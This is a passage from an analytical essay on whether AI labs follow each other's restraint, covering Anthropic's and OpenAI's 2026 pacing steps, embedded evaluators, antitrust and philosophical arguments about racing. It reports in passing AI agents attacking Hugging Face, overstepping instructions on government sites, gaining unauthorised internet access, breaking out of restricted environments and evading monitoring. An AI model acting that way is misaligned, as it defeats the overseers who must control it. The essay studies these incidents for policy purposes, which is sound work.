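Amodei accepts the general point. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." This carries more weight than his story about recruits because it is awkward for the head of a leading lab to admit. He doesn't estimate the size of the effect, and the evidence on copying doesn't show it either. Knowledge can also flow the other way, as when Meta's engineers studied R1.

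### Why the dates can't settle who caused what

Labs can act at similar times without responding to one another. They buy chips from the same few suppliers, read the same papers and hire from the same pool of researchers. Some also share large investors. Siegler notes that Microsoft and Amazon each have big investments in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If two labs receive a new generation of chips in March, train for three months and release models a week apart in June, the second release will look like a response to the first.

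Shared news can also make several labs more cautious at the same time. By August 2026, there had been recent security breaches involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). Each lab could have become more careful because of its own breach, without following another's example. Siegler, who thought the frontier seemed "sort of paused" that August, also lists less flattering explanations: labs might have run short of computing power, wanted to cut their spending before selling shares to the public, or hoped to shut out smaller competitors. Any of these could slow several labs at once.

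A lab can respond to a rival's move before the rival makes it. A lab that expects a rival to release a model in June may release its own in May, and anyone who compares the dates will conclude that the rival was responding.

A change to a lab's existing plan is better evidence that it was responding to a rival than a short gap between their releases. Google had kept LaMDA from the general public for a year and a half, then announced a chatbot within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release, which is hard to explain without ChatGPT. OpenAI released o3-mini when it had said it would, so the timing is not evidence that it was responding to R1. In most other cases, nobody outside the labs knows the original plan.

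It is harder to document labs responding to one another with caution than with speed. Releases are public and dated, but labs usually announce nothing when they decide not to train a model or to test one for another month. Even if labs copied each other's restraint as often as their haste, the public record would contain far more examples of haste.

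## The attempt to slow the frontier in late 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let AI labs pause together. It saw little point in pausing alone, which would only "change who the front-runner is," according to a remark quoted in Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's September essay. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes people growing far more alarmed as they learned the details. Lab employees had also signed an open letter asking governments to support international cooperation on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier," as quoted by the AI Futures Project.

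The letter was about preparing to slow down. Between September and early December, several labs said they favoured actually slowing down, and two of them did so to some extent. Those twelve weeks are a badly controlled test of whether other labs follow when a leader shows restraint.

### Anthropic's plan and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors. And the July attack had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps, which governments and companies would not have to take strictly in order:

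- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
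- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed that day to hosting embedded evaluators and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. It made no promise about how fast it would develop its own models. The only step it took alone was this safety measure, which a lab can adopt without slowing its training.

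Berkowitz reports that the replies came within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right," although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and the details needed working through. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman also backed independent auditors and shared standards, but insisted that pacing did not mean stopping and warned against concentrating power over AI in a few hands.

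A lab gives up almost nothing by posting its agreement on X. How much that agreement tells its rivals depends on whether the labs are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a lab that hears three rivals say they would rather go slowly has learned something useful, because none of them would gain by lying about it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab that planned to race would say the same thing. The statements also had an audience in Washington. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

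OpenAI did give something up when Altman said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private. This relieved some of the pressure to grow, but it didn't commit OpenAI to any particular speed.

Berkowitz found nobody in China having a similar moment.

### OpenAI's September pause

On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Hours later it said it had paused training of its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again as other problems emerged.

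In an account published on 23 October, OpenAI attributed the pause to a security incident in September, although the timing had made it look like a response to the website incidents. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these, barred internet access, and resumed training on 1 October.

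The pause reportedly lasted 11 days, so it would have begun around 20 September, several days before OpenAI announced it. For about half of the pause, rivals had no public announcement to respond to.

The pause did slow OpenAI down, and it came two weeks after Altman had agreed with Amodei. But it is weak evidence that Anthropic's example had spread, because a security failure inside OpenAI is enough to explain it. OpenAI had also halted some development that summer, after the Hugging Face attack and before Amodei's essay appeared. Stopping to fix a failure slows a lab only until the repairs are done, while pacing also requires it to wait when nothing has broken.

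Condon quotes Donald Trump telling reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes," because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay ahead.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the audits are to be internal and external, and that the White House was considering making the framework binding. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia took part in the meeting.

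Basu summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves." That summary is harsh on the audits, which may prove useful, but fair about the speed of development, which the accord does not limit. In Gan's simulation, the accord also leaves each lab's reasons for racing unchanged.

Amodei wrote in November that the accord had recommended steps across the industry similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had proposed. Within three weeks of the first essay, outside scrutiny had gone from one lab's commitment to a shared promise, at least on paper, but limits on speed had not. It is hard to say whether the other labs copied Anthropic or simply accepted what the White House presented, since they all signed on the same day.

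No Chinese developer was part of the accord, and progress with China was between governments. Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, and Amodei welcomed a hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents. Neither safety measure obliges a lab in either country to slow down.

### Making hidden models visible

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. They matter because, in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a safe pace can last only if rivals quickly detect a secret breach, and an outsider who sees only releases may learn of one months late.

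Suppose a lab has promised not to train a certain model, trains it anyway, and uses it in secret for six months before releasing it. Without evaluators, rivals learn of the breach after six months. If an evaluator notices within two weeks and publishes four weeks later, rivals learn of it after six weeks. The lab then has far less time to build a lead and less reason to break its promise.

How much evaluators shorten the lag depends on what they may see and how soon they may publish it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four publish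 independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of some weeks may not matter much for judging a model's safety, but if the reports are used to enforce a pace, each week of delay adds a week to the lag.

METR now works inside both companies. With their permission, it could tell each one whether the other was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how either builds its models. This would differ from its usual work, because an evaluator who studies whether a finished model deceives its users has no particular reason to check that a training run hasn't started.

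As of October, embedded evaluators could find problems in a company's systems but largely depended on the company to fix them and confirm the fixes. Reuters reports that METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, discovered several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in 2026. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

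Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) objects that the comparison leaves out what makes bank supervision work. Bank supervisors matter because a government with serious penalties stands behind them, whereas METR cannot fine anyone.

The grim trigger is a partial answer. If rivals resume racing when an evaluator reports a breach, their response punishes the offending lab without a regulator. But a lab that would be happy to race loses nothing, and the punishment also harms everyone outside the labs. For such labs, Karpf is right that evaluators need legal backing.

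### The steps of 30 November

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wants it to set a minimum standard that individual states could mostly exceed. Companies that complied could still be sued for harm they had carelessly caused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points and adds that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned.

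Amodei also announced two steps Anthropic would take without a law. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. InfoQ put the delay at six weeks or more. Amodei stressed that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted the delay, which makes it a better example of pacing than either of OpenAI's pauses.

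The other step is an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier," Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) calls the speed limit on self-improvement the most novel idea in the essay. Amodei describes the 14 days as a small first step. The waiting period he proposed for the law is reportedly 60 to 90 days.

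The wait doesn't stop research, because the lab can keep using its older models. Suppose a lab normally takes 90 days to get from one frontier model to the next, using its newest model throughout. If research is 1.5 times as fast with that model as with its predecessor, using the predecessor for two weeks instead delays the next model by about five days.

| How much the newest model speeds up research | Delay from a 14-day wait | From 60 days | From 90 days |
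|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |

The rule therefore slows a lab's capabilities research only a little while models are modest helpers, and slows it more as self-improvement speeds up, which is when a limit would be most useful. As Lotz describes it, the wait covers only capabilities research, so safety researchers could presumably use the new model from the first day and have a two-week head start. Much depends on who decides whether a model advances the frontier, and for now Anthropic decides that for itself.

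Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI." Altman and Brockman want labs to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

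A rule of that sort restricts the level of capability, and it slows a lab down only if the safeguards take longer to build than the model. For a model that takes four months to build, safeguards developed in parallel cause no delay if they take three months and a two-month delay if they take six. The OpenAI essay is about future rules and was probably in preparation before Anthropic announced its delay. It can hardly count as a response to that delay, though the two companies were clearly moving in a similar direction.

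### Who actually slowed down

| Date (2026) | What happened | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators | Safety measure |
| 12 September | Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse pacing | Statement |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces a pause in training, which ends on 1 October | Change of speed |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Promised safety measures |
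| October and November | Evaluators start work at Anthropic; OpenAI announces its own agreements | Safety measure |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces its delay and the 14-day wait | Change of speed |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | Statement |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic are confirmed to have changed their pace. Google did not visibly slow down. After Hassabis endorsed pacing, it released four models in seven weeks, ending with Gemini 4 Neon in mid-November. These releases don't prove hypocrisy, since work on the models had probably begun before September, and a lab could slow its next training run while releasing models it has already made. For xAI, the record contains only Musk's post and the accord.

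OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing models, so the industry's attempt to slow down would not have been apparent to a customer comparing products in November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about seven weeks of ending its pause. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks before announcing that it was holding back the next model.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law exists to prevent agreements among competitors to hold back their products, and it makes no general exception for good motives. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and said this was a question for Congress.

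Labs that wanted to agree on a maximum speed would have a similar problem. Amodei acknowledges in the first essay that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Without that support, each lab can still legally slow down on its own, and it can consider a rival's public conduct when deciding whether to do so. Labs can also lobby together for a law that binds all of them.

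A public offer to slow down if others do could be legally risky, because the Federal Trade Commission has brought cases over invitations to collude even when nobody accepted them. A lab's lawyers might therefore object to an announcement clear enough for rivals to rely on, which is the kind game theory recommends. An unconditional step such as Anthropic's delay carries less legal risk, but it gives rivals less reason to match it because the lab hasn't said that its actions depend on theirs.

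A statute would remove most of the difficulty, and its prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. They take control in January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined the calls for a bill, but that the White House may not welcome it. If Trump vetoed it, Congress would need enough votes to override him.

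### "If you don't, we'll know"

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, replied to Amodei's first essay by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to pace the frontier themselves. He wrote that they were free to do so without waiting for the government, and that if they didn't, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture," meaning companies shaping the rules to suit themselves.

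He is right that no law forces a lab to go fast, but his inference is weaker. A lab that slows down alone takes all the losses and gets only part of the safety, so it can sincerely want a rule that it wouldn't follow by itself. Similarly, most people who favour a tax increase don't pay extra before it passes.

But if a lab never gives up anything, nobody can tell whether it is sincere, and Sacks's dare at least specified what would count as evidence. By December both companies had provided some by giving up training time, and Lotz notes that both had acknowledged that this hurt them competitively. The time they gave up is short compared with what they want the law to require. If the reported figures are right, Amodei wants the law to require a wait at least four times as long as the one Anthropic imposes on itself. Competition could explain that gap, since a lab loses less by waiting when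 its rivals must wait too, but his proposal could also be an opening bid in a negotiation.

Karpf applies a similar test to Amodei and concludes that he was very concerned about all this, but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. The sale also makes each later month of restraint more expensive, because a company courting investors has to persuade them that it will keep growing.

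### Does a slowdown protect whoever is ahead?

Anthropic was in the lead when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that everyone slow down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) treats this as a reason not to let the industry police itself. Karpf grants that Amodei may be sincere, but points out that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to tell investors about a market worth $30 trillion. Whether this particular slowdown would favour the leader depends on how the rule works, and is a separate question from whether any company has the right to set the pace.

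Freezing every developer's progress benefits the leader, while slowing only the frontier shrinks its lead. Suppose the leader scores 100 on a capability index and a follower scores 90. If a rule freezes both, the leader keeps its ten-point advantage, and the customers that go with it, for as long as the freeze lasts. If the rule instead limits the frontier to one point a month and lets the follower advance at three, they are level after five months.

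Anthropic's proposed 14-day wait would not affect labs that are catching up, because it applies only to models that advance the frontier. The rest of the proposed law is harder to judge. Audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its budget than a big one. Lawmakers could address this by exempting developers well below the frontier, but a careless developer could then get close to the frontier before anyone inspected its work.

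OpenAI expresses a version of the same worry in its essay, crediting competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. That argument is compatible with a proposal for rivals to agree on limits, though the pairing is odd. Labs can compete on price and usefulness while observing the same limits, as carmakers do under common crash standards.

When the follower is Chinese, most American critics of a slowdown worry instead that it will protect the leader too little. Amodei accepts that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down, and warns that "unpaced" Chinese projects would pull ahead if they exceeded that limit. He proposes combining talks with tighter export controls, which would extend the lead and allow a longer slowdown. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.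 It is less clear why the Chinese government would want to coordinate with a country that was cutting off its access to chips.

The steps taken so far fall well short of that limit. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need a year to catch up if American development halted entirely, and six weeks is little more than a tenth of that. Google, OpenAI and xAI are also still working, so one lab's delay may not have shortened the national lead at all.

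### Too soon, and too many other causes

When Anthropic announced its delay, money was getting tighter across the industry. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% on 5 November, and investors were asking whether spending on AI would pay off. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) ranked that day among the year's worst for technology shares. Postponing a training run saves a lot of money, or frees chips to serve paying customers, so if several labs slow down this winter, their budgets could be the reason. The same pressure might instead lead a lab to speed up, if it decided that only a striking new model would win investors back.

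Security problems are another shared cause, as they were in the summer. Condon reports that several AI companies besides OpenAI had disclosed incidents. Pressure from Congress, which grew after the midterms, also affects all of them.

As of 5 December, rivals had known about Anthropic's delay for five days. Labs plan large training runs months ahead, so a decision by Google or xAI to follow, or to take advantage, might not show until the spring, and perhaps only to an evaluator inside the lab. The clearest sign that restraint had spread would be a rival postponing a run it had the money and chips to start, with no breach of its own to explain the delay. A rival bringing a run forward to use the weeks Anthropic had given up would be equally informative.

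## What a leading lab is responsible for

Labs use predictions about their rivals to excuse their own speed as well as to plan it. Philosophers have studied this kind of excuse since at least the 1970s, often through examples about weapons. Applied to AI, the replaceability argument runs as follows:

1. A lab does wrong by developing dangerous AI quickly only if the world would have been safer had it slowed down.
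2. If the lab slowed down, its rivals would carry on at the same speed. (This is the fixed-rival assumption.)
3. The systems its rivals build would be at least as dangerous as its own.
4. So the world would be no safer if the lab slowed down.
5. So the lab does no wrong by going fast.

Even if rivals' speed is fixed, step 4 doesn't quite follow for a leading lab, because by slowing down it can still delay the frontier by up to the length of its lead. The argument is better suited to a lab whose rivals are level with it or ahead.

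The argument that rivals would build the same systems anyway also applies to benefits. A lab that makes this argument can't take much credit for the diseases its systems cure, because its rivals' systems would have cured them too.

### A job that someone else would take

In *Against Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, a newly qualified chemist who has poor health and small children and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

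A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences, would normally tell George to accept. Williams thinks this leaves out the important idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

George's position resembles the one labs describe, except that the weapons laboratory has only one vacancy, so George keeps the keener chemist out by taking it. When Anthropic trains a frontier model, OpenAI doesn't stop training its own. For the comparison to work, George would have to open a second weapons laboratory alongside the keener chemist's.

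Williams considers whether George's choice might influence other people but dismisses the idea, because George's situation isn't public enough and other chemists have probably made up their minds already. Neither reason applies to a leading AI lab, because its rivals study every release and base their plans partly on what they see.

An employee's position is closer to George's. Axios reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was leaving to avoid contributing to its race with OpenAI. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. But Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Anthropic can presumably replace Coxon, so his absence may barely slow it down, though his resignation did make news.

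### Side effects, spirals and stolen beans

Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* discusses a scientist in much the same position as George. Glover points out that "someone else will do it" would excuse almost anything, since somebody will always take a job as a hired killer or a torturer. But he judges acts by their consequences, so he can't dismiss the excuse merely because it sounds bad, and he asks whether the act really makes no difference.

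A scientist who refuses weapons work often does make a difference, because he can do something more useful instead, and a refusal on principle may change what colleagues think is acceptable. Glover also imagines a scientist who takes the job, works as slowly as he can get away with, and campaigns against such research. His campaign would probably fail, because most people would think him a hypocrite. A lab that builds frontier AI while calling for a slowdown has the same problem, even if its reasons are good.

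Glover uses the term "spiral" for a side effect that feeds on itself. For example, when some people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. An AI race can work the same way, with one lab's early release prompting another's. In a spiral, the premise that rivals would carry on at the same speed is false.

Sometimes each act does too little harm for anyone to notice. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, yet the villagers have again lost their lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager. Similarly, if fifty decisions to shorten testing each bring a dangerous system forward by a week, together they take away almost a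 year of safety work.

Racing also raises a question of fairness. Glover accepts that someone who doesn't help push a car up a hill treats the others unfairly, because they have to push harder. He doesn't think this applies to someone who doesn't vote when their party will win anyway. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) replies that unfairness might be wrong even when it doesn't make others worse off. Racing is more like not helping with the car, because a lab that refuses to slow down makes restraint harder for the labs that do slow down.

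But Glover thinks the excuse is sometimes valid. An unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the weapons job. Refusing only to avoid doing the work personally would put the scientist's moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. Glover would presumably object in the same way to a lab that withdrew from the race knowing that this would increase the total danger.

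### Harm that labs do together

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) disputes the argument's first premise, that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse by itself. Suppose X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference, given the other, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither X nor Y did wrong. Parfit says an act can be wrong as "one of a set of acts that together harm other people." If two labs each release a system that alone would have caused the same disaster, neither is excused by the other's release.

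Parfit says the guilty group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire isn't one of his killers, because it would have been enough for X and Y to act differently.

Applied to AI, this makes the leader's responsibility depend on whether its followers needed to copy it. If each of three labs would have reached a dangerous capability on its own, all three belong to the group. If the two followers could only have reached it by copying the leader, the group contains only the leader, because the leader could have prevented the harm alone. That seems too lenient on followers who knew what they were copying.

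Parfit later changed his mind, writing in a rough draft called *What We Together Do* (1988) that "the mistake was mine" and that there was never a need to appeal to what people do together. He argued that each person should do whatever has the best expected results, given what the others will probably do. In his view, a group may still have acted wrongly when every member acted rightly, but only individuals can deserve blame.

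On this view, X should still not shoot as long as there is some chance that Y will miss. But a lab's defence now depends entirely on its prediction about its rivals. Parfit's standard for such predictions is what a person has reason to believe, and if someone's beliefs are unreasonable, "they cannot justify his acts." A lab that assumes its rivals won't respond, without having looked for evidence, doesn't meet that standard.

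### Does being ahead add responsibility?

Labs in a race are not in identical positions. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) considers an imaginary company, OpenMind, that leads the race to build working digital copies of human brains. OpenMind might justify mistreating such a copy by saying that its competitors would otherwise get ahead. The paper calls this reasoning self-fulfilling, because if every company follows it, they create the competition each of them feared. It also says that OpenMind, as the front runner, has "a special burden" not to contribute to the race.

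There are good reasons to think the leading lab has more responsibility than its followers. Nobody else can yet build what the leader can, so the leader decides when a new danger first exists, and others learn from its success that the thing is possible. It can also wait for at least part of its lead and still come first. Finally, it knows the most. If a lab's duties depend on what it has reason to believe, a lab that has watched its newest model evade its monitors has duties that a follower with a weaker model doesn't have yet.

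On the other hand, a follower one month behind may matter just as much. It limits how long the leader can wait, and its willingness to cut corners limits how careful the leader can be. If the follower slowed down, the leader could too. But if the leader slows down alone, a less careful lab may overtake it.

Suppose the leader has a 70% chance of arriving first, with a system that has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Its only rival has a 30% chance of arriving first, with a system that has a 20% chance of causing one. If only the first system matters, the total risk is

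$$0.7 \times 10\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 13\%.$$

The leader then slows down to do more safety work. This cuts the risk from its own system to 5%, but gives the rival a 60% chance of arriving first. If the rival doesn't change, the total becomes

$$0.4 \times 5\% + 0.6 \times 20\% = 14\%.$$

The leader's caution has slightly raised the total risk. But the total would fall below the original 13% if the risk from the rival's system fell below about 18.3%, so the rival would need to become only a little more careful.

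| What the rival does when the leader slows | Rival's chance of being first | Risk from rival's system | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts corners to win | 60% | 25% | 17% |
| Doesn't change | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| Takes more care at the same speed | 60% | 15% | 11% |
| Takes more care and slows down as much | 30% | 15% | 8% |

The leader doesn't have to be sure that its rival will respond well to a slowdown. If it thinks the rival will either change nothing or take more care at the same speed, slowing down lowers the expected risk as long as the rival is more than one-third likely to take more care.

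A larger lead would also reduce the risk. If the slowdown raised the rival's chance of arriving first to only 40%, the total risk would fall to 11%, even if the rival changed nothing.

The leader's decision also depends on how dangerous it thinks its rival is. If the risk from the rival's system had been below about 16.7% from the start, slowing down would have lowered the total risk even if the rival did not respond. A lab is a poor judge of its rival's risk, since its staff chose to work there and may never have seen the rival's safety work. If two labs each believe that the other is twice as dangerous, at most one can be right, but both will think they have a duty to win.

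Williams and Glover would probably disagree about the 14% case. By slowing down, the leader cuts the risk from its own system from 7 percentage points to 2, while the risk from the rival's rises from 6 to 12. Someone who thinks we are specially responsible for our own acts will give the leader credit for reducing its own share, but someone who counts only the total will say the leader should have kept going.

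Williams objected to holding people responsible for what others do, a doctrine that Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) calls negative responsibility. A lab that uses his objection to deny responsibility for the haste it provokes in its rivals can't also use their haste to excuse its own. If the lab is responsible for its rivals' choices, that includes the choices it causes as well as the ones it would like to prevent.

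### Leading in order to influence others

Anthropic's reason for being at the frontier doesn't assume that its rivals' behavior is fixed. Amodei argues that its race to the top can make the whole industry less risky than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. He says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

He also concedes a "real tension," because leading gives a lab more influence, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

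Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic pushes its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a "race to the top" on safety. He thinks Anthropic's own standards are still far too low, so getting rivals to match them isn't worth a faster race. A lab also doesn't need the lead if it can influence others from second place or joint first.

The footnote weakens the case for leading more than Amodei acknowledges. If the world is safer with Anthropic than without it, that would justify the company's existence. Leading is justified only if the influence gained from being first outweighs the harm from speeding up the race.

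In the 13% example, suppose the leading lab persuades its rival to cut the risk from the rival's system from 20% to 18%, which lowers the total risk to 12.4%. If the lab instead slows down, it has a 40% chance of arriving first with a 5% risk, and it persuades the rival to cut its risk only to 19%, for a total of 13.4%. Leading looks safer by one percentage point. But if the extra speed it causes raises the risk from both labs' systems by more than about 8% in relative terms, slowing down is safer. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to know which is larger.

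Amodei also cites Anthropic's record as evidence, saying the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Even a perfect record of sacrifice would show that Anthropic was sincere without showing that its lead had made its rivals safer.

### What a leader should do

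A lab should count the responses it provokes from rivals among the effects of its decisions. Before it trains or releases a frontier model, it could write down what it expects each rival to do if it goes ahead and if it waits, then later compare these predictions with what happened. Glover's spirals and Parfit's requirement of reasonable beliefs are both reasons to do this. The lab also has to be honest about how little its restraint may achieve. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a lab that almost stops its capability research achieves only 27% of what a common rule would.

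The leader should then try to improve those responses by making conditional commitments that others can verify. Parfit discusses agreements in which each person promises to cooperate if everyone else makes the same promise. Nobody risks cooperating alone, and anyone who stays out prevents the agreement from taking effect. He thinks such agreements rarely work in large groups because unanimity is so hard to get, but only a handful of labs are at the frontier. They also require people to trust one another, and rival labs have little reason to, so evaluators inside each lab would have to make up for some of the missing trust. Until the law is clearer, antitrust advice may limit what labs can offer each other.

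A leading lab should reveal its internal capabilities partly because hidden progress makes commitments to a safe pace harder to keep, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* found. But it would have this duty even without any agreement, because governments and the public can't make reasonable decisions about a danger that only one company has seen.

Disclosure can also speed up a race. Axios reported that OpenAI revealed its stronger unreleased model in September 2026 and announced that the model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. This gave the public important information about what AI could do, but it also showed every competitor how much it had to do to catch up. A lab could avoid some of this acceleration by promptly giving evaluators and governments full reports on dangerous capabilities and safety failures while keeping its training methods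 secret.

A lab that is ahead should use its lead to work on safety. Amodei gives the best practical reason: current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. A lab that says a careful company should be in front, and then uses its lead only to get further ahead, has abandoned the reason it gave for leading. How much time it should give to safety depends on the size of its lead. A lab six months ahead of its nearest rival can accept a long delay, but one that is two weeks ahead can do little alone.

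The leader should also back common rules. Parfit argued in 1984 that someone can make the best choice available, given what others are doing, and still fail to do what they ought. They should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better together, and persuade it to do so if they can. His later view supports the same duty whenever persuasion has a reasonable chance of working.

Senior people at several labs have taken a step in that direction. Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, all signed the July 2026 employees' letter on pacing, according to Fortune. But Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said OpenAI had tried to weaken or block proposals in Massachusetts and other states to make outside audits compulsory, according to Axios. A lab may have reasonable objections to a particular bill. But if it says it can't be more careful unless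 its rivals are too, and then opposes rules that would require them to be, it is partly responsible for the situation it uses as an excuse.

### When a follower should step aside

OpenAI's 2018 Charter places a more demanding duty on a lab that is behind. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. So it promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

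In the 13% example, if the rival steps aside, the total risk falls to 10% at the leader's original speed, and to 5% if the leader then slows down. The leader could not reduce the risk by nearly this much alone. The clause also reverses the replaceability argument, since a follower has less reason to build the technology if a careful lab is going to build it anyway.

A weakness of the clause is that OpenAI itself would have had to decide that a competitor was careful enough to deserve its help, when it had the most to lose by admitting this. The Charter names no outside judge. It also says that OpenAI has to be on "the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society. Anthropic now makes much the same argument for leading. A company that believes this will find it hard to accept that it should give up that position.

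OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. But the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). In them, OpenAI says it expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further.

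The new promise is vaguer, and OpenAI made it just as the old one was becoming relevant. By then, Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful lab, was valued about as highly as OpenAI. By September, Axios reported that OpenAI's leaders were openly invoking the arrival of AGI, so it would have been hard to argue that the two-year trigger was still far off. The main dispute would have been over whether Anthropic was careful enough to qualify.

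### If China won't slow down

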